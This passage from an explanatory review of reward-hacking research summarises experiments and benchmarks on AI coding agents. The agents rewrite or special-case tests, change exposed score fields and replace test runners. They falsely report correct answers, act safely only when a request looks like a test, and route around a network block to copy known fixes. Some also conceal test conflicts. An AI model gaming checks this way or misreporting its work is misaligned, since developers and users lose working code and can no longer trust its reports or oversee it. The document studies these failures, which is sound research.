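The 20 tasks make up 2 percent of the training set, and Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in the same proportion of levels. Those levels helped because the reward there was correct, as it is in the third row of the table. In the second row, the grader rewards the wrong thing in the tasks where passing the tests is different from fixing the bug, so adding more of these tasks would make the problem worse.

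The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose has the same problem. It trains the agent more often on levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best achievable. In the corner maze, this taught the mouse to seek the cheese even when only 1 percent of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. But they assume that the reward in such levels is reliable, and acknowledge that in practice it may not be. In the second row, the agent that tries to fix bugs falls short on exactly the 20 tasks that can only be passed by cheating. The method would select those tasks more often and push the agent harder towards special-casing.

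Real training sets probably contain some tasks of this kind, since Anthropic traced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing to reward hacking during training. Even a few such tasks can determine which of the two aims scores better if the aims agree on all other tasks, so their frequency would matter a great deal.

Sometimes the grader has learned a spurious correlation. Developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model can come to favour long or flattering answers because these features accompanied the preferred answers in its training data. The language model it grades then learns to write such answers. The grader's failure to learn the right concept causes this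 reward hacking, and even a perfectly capable agent could exploit that failure.

### The vulnerability games

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested whether language models learn to exploit flaws of this kind without being told to. The researchers built four training tasks, called "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the games in more detail.

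One game mixed harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use. This game is the most similar to the pneumonia study because the style of a request was a proxy for whether it was safe to answer, as the hospital was for the disease.

In another game, the models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct, with only occasional audits. They learned to say their answers were correct whether or not they were. An example with invented rewards shows why. Suppose that claiming to be correct earns 1 point if nobody checks, a false claim loses 1 point if someone does, and admitting an error earns 0. If an auditor checks one answer in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so hiding a failure earns more than admitting it, as in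 the second row of the table.

In a third game, the models wrote summaries and were scored on how many words and phrases the summaries shared with a reference text. The models learned to copy text, which raised the score without improving the summaries. In the last game, the models wrote code in a file that also contained an exposed field for the score, and they learned to change the score directly.

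According to IBM Research, the models found the exploits in the self-grading and request-style games by chance. The reward then made those exploits more common. In the summary game, the scoring favoured copying from the start, so the model didn't need to discover an exploit by chance. Neither process requires the model to plan. Even changing the score field could begin as a chance edit that was rewarded, then become a learned reflex without the model understanding what the field was for.

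The results still count against one version of the missing-intelligence explanation, in which models cheat because they have become worse at the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that ordinary measures of task performance sometimes held steady or improved as the models learned to exploit the loopholes. But the games do not show whether the models knew that their designers would object, so a model may have missed the point of the task or understood it and ignored it.

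How far the exploits transfer to other tasks might help settle this. A model that has learned only to respond to a style of writing should not start editing score fields, whereas a model with a general disposition to seek reward might readily do so. The researchers found that the exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways", which falls between these two possibilities. IBM Research's account makes the exploits sound more like general skills than this result supports. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a separate experiment with coding tasks that also found limited generalisation. Its researchers concluded that their models had learned a wide range of hacks and a slight drive to use them, but not a general disposition.

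When the researchers fine-tuned a student model on the outputs of a teacher that had learned to cheat in the vulnerability games, the student learned to cheat too. It could have learned this by imitation, without ever receiving a reward for it. In several cases, though, the exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from models that had copied them.

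### When the model can state the right concept

The argument from shortcut learning depends on the assumption that a system that uses the wrong cue has not learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using networks that sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In one training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The trained network did badly on birds with the wrong background, and its accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was only 38.4 percent.

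But when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94 percent on its hardest group without further training. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 percent, so the first network had learned to tell the birds apart almost as well, but gave the background too much weight when there was one. The researchers could largely correct this error by retraining only the network's last layer on a small set of pictures in which background did not predict the type of bird.

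These networks had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, which probably helped them recognise birds. That makes them more like language models, which also start their later training with a lot of knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data with networks that had no earlier training.

This finding has limits. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) combined photographs with handwritten digits, a very simple cue that always predicted the right answer in training. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24 to 68.12 percent, still well below the 87.75 percent of a network trained without the misleading cue. The network seems to have lost some knowledge of the photographs, although it could still tell vehicles from animals almost as well as usual. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025)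 likewise found that learning a shortcut both strengthens the wrong cue and weakens the right one, and that no single layer is responsible. A wrong cue can therefore leave the right concept mostly intact or partly damage it, and only testing can show which has happened.

Agents can also track one thing and act on another. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in a trained maze-solving agent that tracked the location of the cheese. The agent nonetheless pursued different goals in different contexts, and the researchers could redirect it by changing a single internal value.

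There is some evidence that the CoinRun agent, too, was closer to the right behaviour than it looked. Armstrong and colleagues had their system propose two goals that fitted the agent's training, and a person picked the one about the coin. After another 100,000 steps of training, compared with the original 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. This result comes from a company promoting its own method, but so little extra training is unlikely to have taught the agent the game from scratch.

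Shah and colleagues count an error as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little prompting or further training would get it to do so. Otherwise they count the error as a failure of capability. In one example, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. They then gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns. Gopher asked "What's 6?", although the prompt had told it to give the answer when all the values were known. After the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8.

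Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it had learned from ten similar examples to ask a question before answering, and it did so even when the question was pointless. The examples had low success-state diversity because they all ended the same way, and no reward was involved.

This is still a lack of intelligence if intelligence includes applying what one knows. That is a reasonable definition, since we would not say that a student who can recite a rule but never uses it has fully understood it. But under that definition, the missing-intelligence explanation no longer predicts that more capable models will cheat less. If the agent has the concept but something else controls its behaviour, a more capable model may have the same problem, while a small amount of training on the right cases could fix it.

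For the date function, the equivalent of the grey background is the same bug with no tests to special-case. If the agent then repairs the function properly, it has a working concept of a fixed bug, and the presence of the tests must have led it to do something other than fix it. If it leaves the function broken and says it is finished, it may lack the concept, or it may have been unable to find the error and unwilling to say so. Repeating the experiment with an easier bug would help distinguish these two explanations.

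## Training experiments on other causes of cheating

Giving an agent the leap-year bug without tests would help show what the agent knows, but not how it came to special-case tests. To find that out, researchers change one feature of a model's training, such as whether cheating earns reward, what the prompt says about cheating, or what the model has read about it.

### Rewarded cheating

The last section's table included 20 invented tasks where the fix was out of reach but special-casing worked. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on tasks that were nearly all like this. The models were given 1,461 hard programming-contest problems and a test program with three known exploits. One exploit was to end the program with a success signal before any failure was recorded. In one version,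 the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a request) described all three exploits. A stricter grader, not used in training, checked whether the code really worked.

Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, all four models passed the exploitable tests more and more often, but their pass rate on the strict grader stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The models could solve almost none of the problems, so honest attempts received almost no reward. The experiment shows that training can teach models to cheat on tasks they can't do, but it provides little evidence about models that could have done the task.

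*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a task that its models could learn to do. The model has to combine some given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the researchers always know whether the model solved the puzzle.

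The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these solutions were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find an answer. The models still almost never cheated after imitating these solutions. But after reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles.

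When the researchers removed the roughly 190 examples of cheating from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. So inability does not explain the 96 percent. Both versions trained with the same flawed reward, so the reward does not fully explain it either. The examples made the difference, though possibly just by showing the model an exploit that it would otherwise never have found. That would have raised f, the chance of finding an exploit, more than t, the chance of taking it.

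Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than one way to cheat. On a separate set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent over the two stages of training. The model hard-coded the visible tests on these problems, whereas it had rewritten the test file on the number puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models generalise a disposition to exploit proxies rather than a particular technique. But the effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate the same contaminated data but almost never cheated on the puzzles, even after reinforcement learning.

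Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model-building team, encountered cheating that earned reward while training a much larger coding agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next. Many of the training tasks came from bugs that programmers had already fixed on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the correct fixes were online. The team removed the most direct links and records leading to them, but later in training the agent learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the project again and look up the answer. The team then blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a network-access term such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

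After this change, the Qwen team found by manual inspection that the cheating had effectively stopped. As training continued with the block in place, the agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130. The team gives no cheating rate for either version. The block removed the opportunity to cheat, so the agent might still have looked up fixes if it could. This kind of cheating also differs from special-casing because a copied fix works, so a hidden test would not catch it. But the agent would have learned to look up fixes instead of making them.

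### Permission to cheat during training

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic trained models on coding environments from its own production training, after giving them information about possible exploits. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. But when the researchers told the models in the system prompt during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become misaligned more widely. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

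The change in the prompt did not affect how well the models could program. Plausibly, a model that cheats without permission learns to do what it is not supposed to do, while one that has permission is just following instructions. This favours the distinct-failure explanation, because permission could make this difference only if the model already associated cheating with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny think models acquire this association from the text they first train on.

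They reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described two exploits, and models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Without permission to cheat, the cheating models' average scores on a set of misalignment tests ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. With permission, they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

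Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then defended this view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment tests, worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Some of the increase in misalignment appeared before the reinforcement learning. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

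A reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models and compared them with models trained the same way but without working exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. Wider misalignment appeared in some models and tests but not others. For one model, they also varied whether the prompt permitted cheating, and the versions given inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two of the tests.

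So it is uncertain how reliably permission prevents wider misalignment. Permission can also affect cheating itself. Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during training, and when they removed the instruction afterwards, the model almost stopped cheating. It had apparently learned to cheat when told to, rather than whenever it could. But the instruction also led the model to solve fewer puzzles early in training, and it only partly recovered.

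### Honest answers that increased cheating

If models cheated only because training had rewarded cheating, a perfect grader would prevent it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. The model special-cased 28 percent of the time. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

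They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own honest answers but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. Afterwards, it special-cased more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on honest answers with the instruction left in, it special-cased less often.

The likely reason is that the training examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code. In one of them, the model noticed that a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to pass the test but wrote a correct function instead. Half of the examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. Because the instruction had been removed, the model was learning to think about passing the tests without being asked to.

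Similarly, an agent fixing the date function might consider returning 2 for 28 February and 1 March, decide against it, and repair the function properly. Rewarding the repair also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, including the thought of special-casing those dates.

This result is hard to explain by a spurious correlation between passing tests and writing good code. The training examples broke that correlation, because the honest answers were correct but failed the incorrect test. In CoinRun, a few examples that separated the goal from the proxy helped the agent learn the goal. Here, cheating increased even though every training example separated the two.

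Training on the same examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The researchers did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat.

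### Reading about reward hacking

Language models learn from text how AI systems tend to behave. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They generated two large collections of synthetic documents, one describing a Claude that often reward hacks and the other describing a Claude that never does. Neither collection contained examples of reward hacking.

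The researchers trained several models further on one of the two document collections, then gave them tasks that invited shortcuts, such as writing a glowing product review from a list of specifications. Another model judged whether each response counted as reward hacking. In the two most capable models, the training changed the rate of reward hacking in the direction the documents described.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents saying Claude reward hacks | After documents saying it never does |
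|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The researchers also noticed that training on these documents made the models less capable, and models without this training wrote correct code more often. If lower ability were driving the change in cheating, both collections should have increased it, but only one did, and the other reduced it. This is good evidence that what a model reads about its own behaviour can affect its disposition.

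But the effects were small and inconsistent. The documents about a cheating Claude did not increase cheating in one of the smaller models, and the researchers do not know why. The judge's criteria were also loose enough that an innocent response could meet some of them. In a clearer test, where the model could overwrite the code that graded it, attempts rose only from 0.02 to 0.09 percent of cases. Realistic further training brought the rate back to about zero, though slight increases in milder reward hacking remained.

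Later training may hide a disposition without removing it. In another experiment, the researchers gave models a round of ordinary training, and the models then showed very little reward-seeking. The researchers next put them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude cheating became much more reward-seeking than the others.

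Training on documents can also teach a model how to cheat without making it much more likely to do so. Golechha and colleagues trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models named the exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, they almost never used the exploits unless the prompt encouraged them to.

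### Models that were slow to learn cheating

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models on them with reinforcement learning. The group tried many variations, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

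GPT-OSS and Qwen cheated at about the same rate when asked to, so the difference in how often they cheated unasked is hard to attribute to ability. Dividing the unasked rate by the asked rate gives about 0.7 for GPT-OSS and less than 0.15 for Qwen. These ratios are only rough estimates of t, because asking a model to find exploits also makes it look harder for them. The models also differ in many ways besides their dispositions, so the comparison does not show what made GPT-OSS more willing to cheat.

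A flawed reward can reinforce cheating only if the model sometimes tries it, and some models try it more readily than others. This may explain why EleutherAI struggled with Qwen 3, and why six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to solve the puzzle instead of cheating. But model family alone does not determine whether a model learns to cheat. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, both Olmo models learned to cheat after learning about exploits only from documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

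### How far a trained habit spreads

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to encourage broader reward hacking but still found the limited generalisation mentioned in the last section. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on varied programming environments designed so that no single exploit would work in all of them. They did not tell the models about the exploits beforehand.

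Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before doing so. It also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, an exploit that worked across tasks meant to require different exploits.

The trained models also cheated more in environments they had not seen before, including a chess game against a strong program, though the increase was large in some environments and small in others. A model would often try the first exploit it thought of and then stop. In one maze task, the code that calculated the reward was exploitable, and a model could have found it by searching the computer's files. The models rarely looked, but the few times they found the code, they exploited it.

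Yudelson and Ivanov base their conclusion on this unevenness, because they would expect a general drive for reward to increase cheating more evenly. The maze result also fits an agent that is willing to cheat (high t) but bad at finding ways to do it (low f). The researchers acknowledge that limited capability may be part of the explanation, and so may a slight penalty on long answers that could have discouraged exploration. More capable models with the same training might therefore cheat in more places.

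Learning to cheat did not make the models more broadly misaligned. Both showed almost no misalignment on most of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study, though Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models partway through training that reward hacking was terrible and that they must never do it. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, even though it now broke an explicit rule, and results on the other tests barely changed.

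### Byrnes's account by training stage

In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that different stages of training leave different faults because each stage encourages whatever scores well on its own measure. Byrnes also argues that more of a given kind of training leads to more of the corresponding fault.

| Training stage | What scores well | Fault Byrnes expects |
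|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Predicting what comes next | Human vices found in the text, such as jealousy and spite |
| Learning from people's preferences | Answers that people approve of | Flattery |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | Passing tests or matching an answer key | Satisfying the checker by any means, like a genie that grants wishes too literally |
| Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge | Convincing the judge | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool |

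On this account, an agent trained mainly with automatic checkers would special-case the date function because that passes the tests. An agent trained mainly with a model as judge would be more likely to write something that looked like a real fix and describe it convincingly. Byrnes expects the second agent to be less literal-minded, because a language model judge can usually work out roughly what the instructions meant.

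Current models go through several of these stages, so Byrnes expects them to work out from context which kind of grader they face and behave accordingly. This behaviour would be reward-seeking in the sense used here, although Byrnes takes no position on the motives behind it.

The proposal is a useful way to organise the evidence, but Byrnes mostly supports it by matching well-known incidents to how the models were trained. Byrnes also warns that language-model alignment is not their main field and that they rely on other people's reports. The experiments show that the training stages interact. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only when imitation was combined with reinforcement learning. The examples it imitated also seem to have influenced which exploit it used.

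Byrnes's account can accommodate some of this. In reply to a comment, Byrnes notes that a model trained only to imitate the output of a ruthless optimiser can become one itself. But this makes it harder to tell which stage of training caused a fault. If an agent special-cases tests, its own reinforcement learning may have rewarded special-casing, or it may have learned the habit by imitating another model.

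### From these experiments to frontier models

Developers can raise or lower cheating with training changes that are not aimed at ability. Removing about 190 bad examples, changing the instruction attached to honest answers, and describing Claude differently in documents each changed how much models cheated. These results are hard to explain by missing intelligence, especially those from *Countdown-Code*, where the version of the model that cheated less also solved more puzzles.

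These experiments show that each of these causes can produce cheating, but not how common each one is or whether any of them explains cheating by frontier models. Most of the models were much smaller than frontier models, and the researchers often planted the exploits or told the models about them. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits in training without such help. Qwen's agent did discover its own exploits during a developer's real training, but that case was measured the least.

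A developer would have to repeat part of a frontier model's training without the suspected cause to identify why the model cheats. For example, Anthropic could find the training tasks that rewarded special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct their graders, and check whether the retrained model still special-cased. If it did, the behavior might have come from the pretraining text, the examples the model was fine-tuned on, or the reasoning that accompanied its honest answers.

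## Tests with planted shortcuts and impossible tasks

Only a developer can retrain a frontier model to find out why it cheats, but outside researchers can test whether the finished model cheats only when it cannot succeed honestly. If it also cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, inability does not fully explain the cheating.

Some tests plant a shortcut in a task that can also be done honestly. For example, researchers might ask a model to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and leave a file of expected answers where the model can find it. Other tests make honest success impossible. If a test expects the function to count 3 days between 28 February and 1 March 2024 instead of 2, a correct function will fail, so the model can pass only by cheating.

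Cheating is easier to count on impossible tasks, but only solvable tasks can show whether an agent cheats when it doesn't need to.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in large open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so no consistent program can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known correct fix or the unrepaired code could pass.

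The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests and, if a test contradicted the task description, to stop and explain the problem rather than shape their code to pass it. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 passed about half of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems. Some of the difference may be because bug reports leave more room for doubt than contest problems, which describe exactly what the program should do.

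In one SWE-bench task, the agent had to make a program use new names for two settings instead of outdated ones. The altered test required the program to use the outdated name when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Other cheats took programming skill and are harder to explain as misunderstandings. GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that counted how often it had been called and gave a different answer the second time.

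### Clearer instructions and permission to stop

Some of this cheating depends on the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting contest problems, and all four prohibited editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests, a contradictory request. They still did so when the researchers removed the demand to pass all the tests. With the strictest version, which told the agents to stop if they found a flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent.

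Unclear instructions therefore explain most of GPT-5's cheating on these contest problems, but much less of its cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where similar strict instructions reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found an even larger effect with newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. For example, one task was to write a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the function rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the description and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

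Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence giving the description priority over the tests. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this sentence.

This supports the ambiguity explanation, because the original instructions gave the agents a reason to satisfy the wrong test. But ambiguity doesn't explain why the three models that cheated disclosed the conflict clearly in only 27 percent of cases. A programmer who thought the client wanted the odd test to pass would normally still mention the problem, since the client might not know the test was wrong.

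An agent can't honestly pass an impossible task, but it can say that the task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues told agents to do this in their main experiment, but kept sending back the failed tests for another attempt. When they let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

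GPT-5 and o3 could evidently recognise many of the impossible tasks and ask for help, so a lack of ability does not explain why they cheated on those tasks when they had no option to ask. They may have cheated because the only alternative was to keep failing. That would still be a fault in their disposition, but developers can reduce it by giving agents an accepted way to stop.

### Shortcuts in solvable tasks

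The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* include cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. They can be done honestly, and the instructions do not mention cheating. In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. Instead, it listed the files on the computer, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two steps. With the index removed, o3 solved the task honestly, so inability does not explain why it copied the answers.

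The 13 models in the benchmark have cheating rates from 0 to 13.9 percent on standard tasks. The harder tasks contain the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
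| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard tasks. This suggests that the models differ in disposition, but the comparison is imperfect because a task counts as solved if the output is correct, even if the agent copied it.

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same pretrained model. It trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, but applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero cheated far more in all four families of tasks. One would expect this if outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

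Protecting the grader's files and checking each step more strictly reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The steady solve rate helps show whether the agents could have succeeded honestly, but only for cheats that produced correct output, as o3's did. Many cheats, such as made-up results, would have failed the final check anyway, so an agent that fabricated results because it was stuck would count as failing both before and after the change.

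*BAITBENCH* (August 2026) reports much higher rates. Seven agents built models to predict a number or a label from tables of data, aiming for the best score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the models on a hidden set where the planted shortcuts did not work.

In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a customer. The number to predict depended partly on the other data in the row and partly on a fixed amount specific to that customer. The same customers appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could score well by looking up each customer's average. This didn't help on the hidden set, where all the customers were new. In another task, rows in the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than chance.

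The judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8 percent. Kimi's rate was low partly because it often recorded no experiments. In the runs where it recorded at least one, the rate was 46.8 percent.

The coin-flip task had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 16.3 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for the customer task and 72.5 percent for the near-copies. It should have had the highest if agents cheated only when honest success was impossible. However, agents often looked at the test answers in the coin-flip task, and the judges counted this as reward hacking only when the final solution depended on it.

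The 57.1 percent figure probably overestimates deliberate cheating, because the judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a model with a good public score and a poor hidden one. Using a customer's average is sensible if the same customers will appear again, and the basic instructions did not say they wouldn't.

The validity rule made this clearer by warning about overlapping entities and duplicates, but it lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, to 54.0 percent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. *BAITBENCH* is good evidence that agents submit misleading results when they could have found a real pattern, but weaker evidence that they do so deliberately.

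### Detecting cheating

When a task can be solved honestly, researchers need a way to tell cheating from honest work. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three methods on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They kept some tests hidden from the agents, checked whether the agents had edited the test files, and asked language models to judge the solutions. They then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

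A hidden test would catch the special-cased date function, but hidden tests don't reliably identify reward hacking. Of the 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, only seven were reward hacking. Three used a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs but not all, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Another three solutions, by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed the hidden tests with a rule of thumb that did not really solve the problem. Claude Code also sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so researchers who check only submissions that pass the visible tests would miss these attempts.

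The language-model judges did better. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known case of reward hacking. But there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems, and the researchers mostly did not review unflagged solutions. Judging is also harder on larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

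The *EVILGENIE* results also show what agents do when they fail. The table covers the 145 problems with a clear right answer. Cheating means hard-coding answers or changing the tests.

| Agent | Solved | Honest but wrong | Rule of thumb | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0.7% |

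In the remaining 3.4 percent of cases, Gemini deleted the test files after passing the tests, which did not help its score.

All three agents failed on many problems but rarely cheated. Codex submitted about 30 honest but wrong solutions for each one that cheated. Getting stuck therefore does not by itself make these agents cheat, even when they can see the tests. Claude Code's heuristic solutions are harder to classify. One of its programs solved small cases properly and returned 0 for all large ones, which could be a best effort or a way to pass more tests.

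The agents cheated much more on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. One problem had many correct answers, but its test accepted only the arbitrary pair 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an arbitrary but correct answer than a wrong one. That would help explain why GPT-5 cheated so little on the impossible contest problems in *ImpossibleBench*, although its instructions there were also stricter.

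### How difficulty affects cheating

All 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. For models that almost never cheated, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the increase is too small to be convincing on its own, but the pattern across all the models is strong. Cheating also rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first where agents could not check their work against the grader's criteria.

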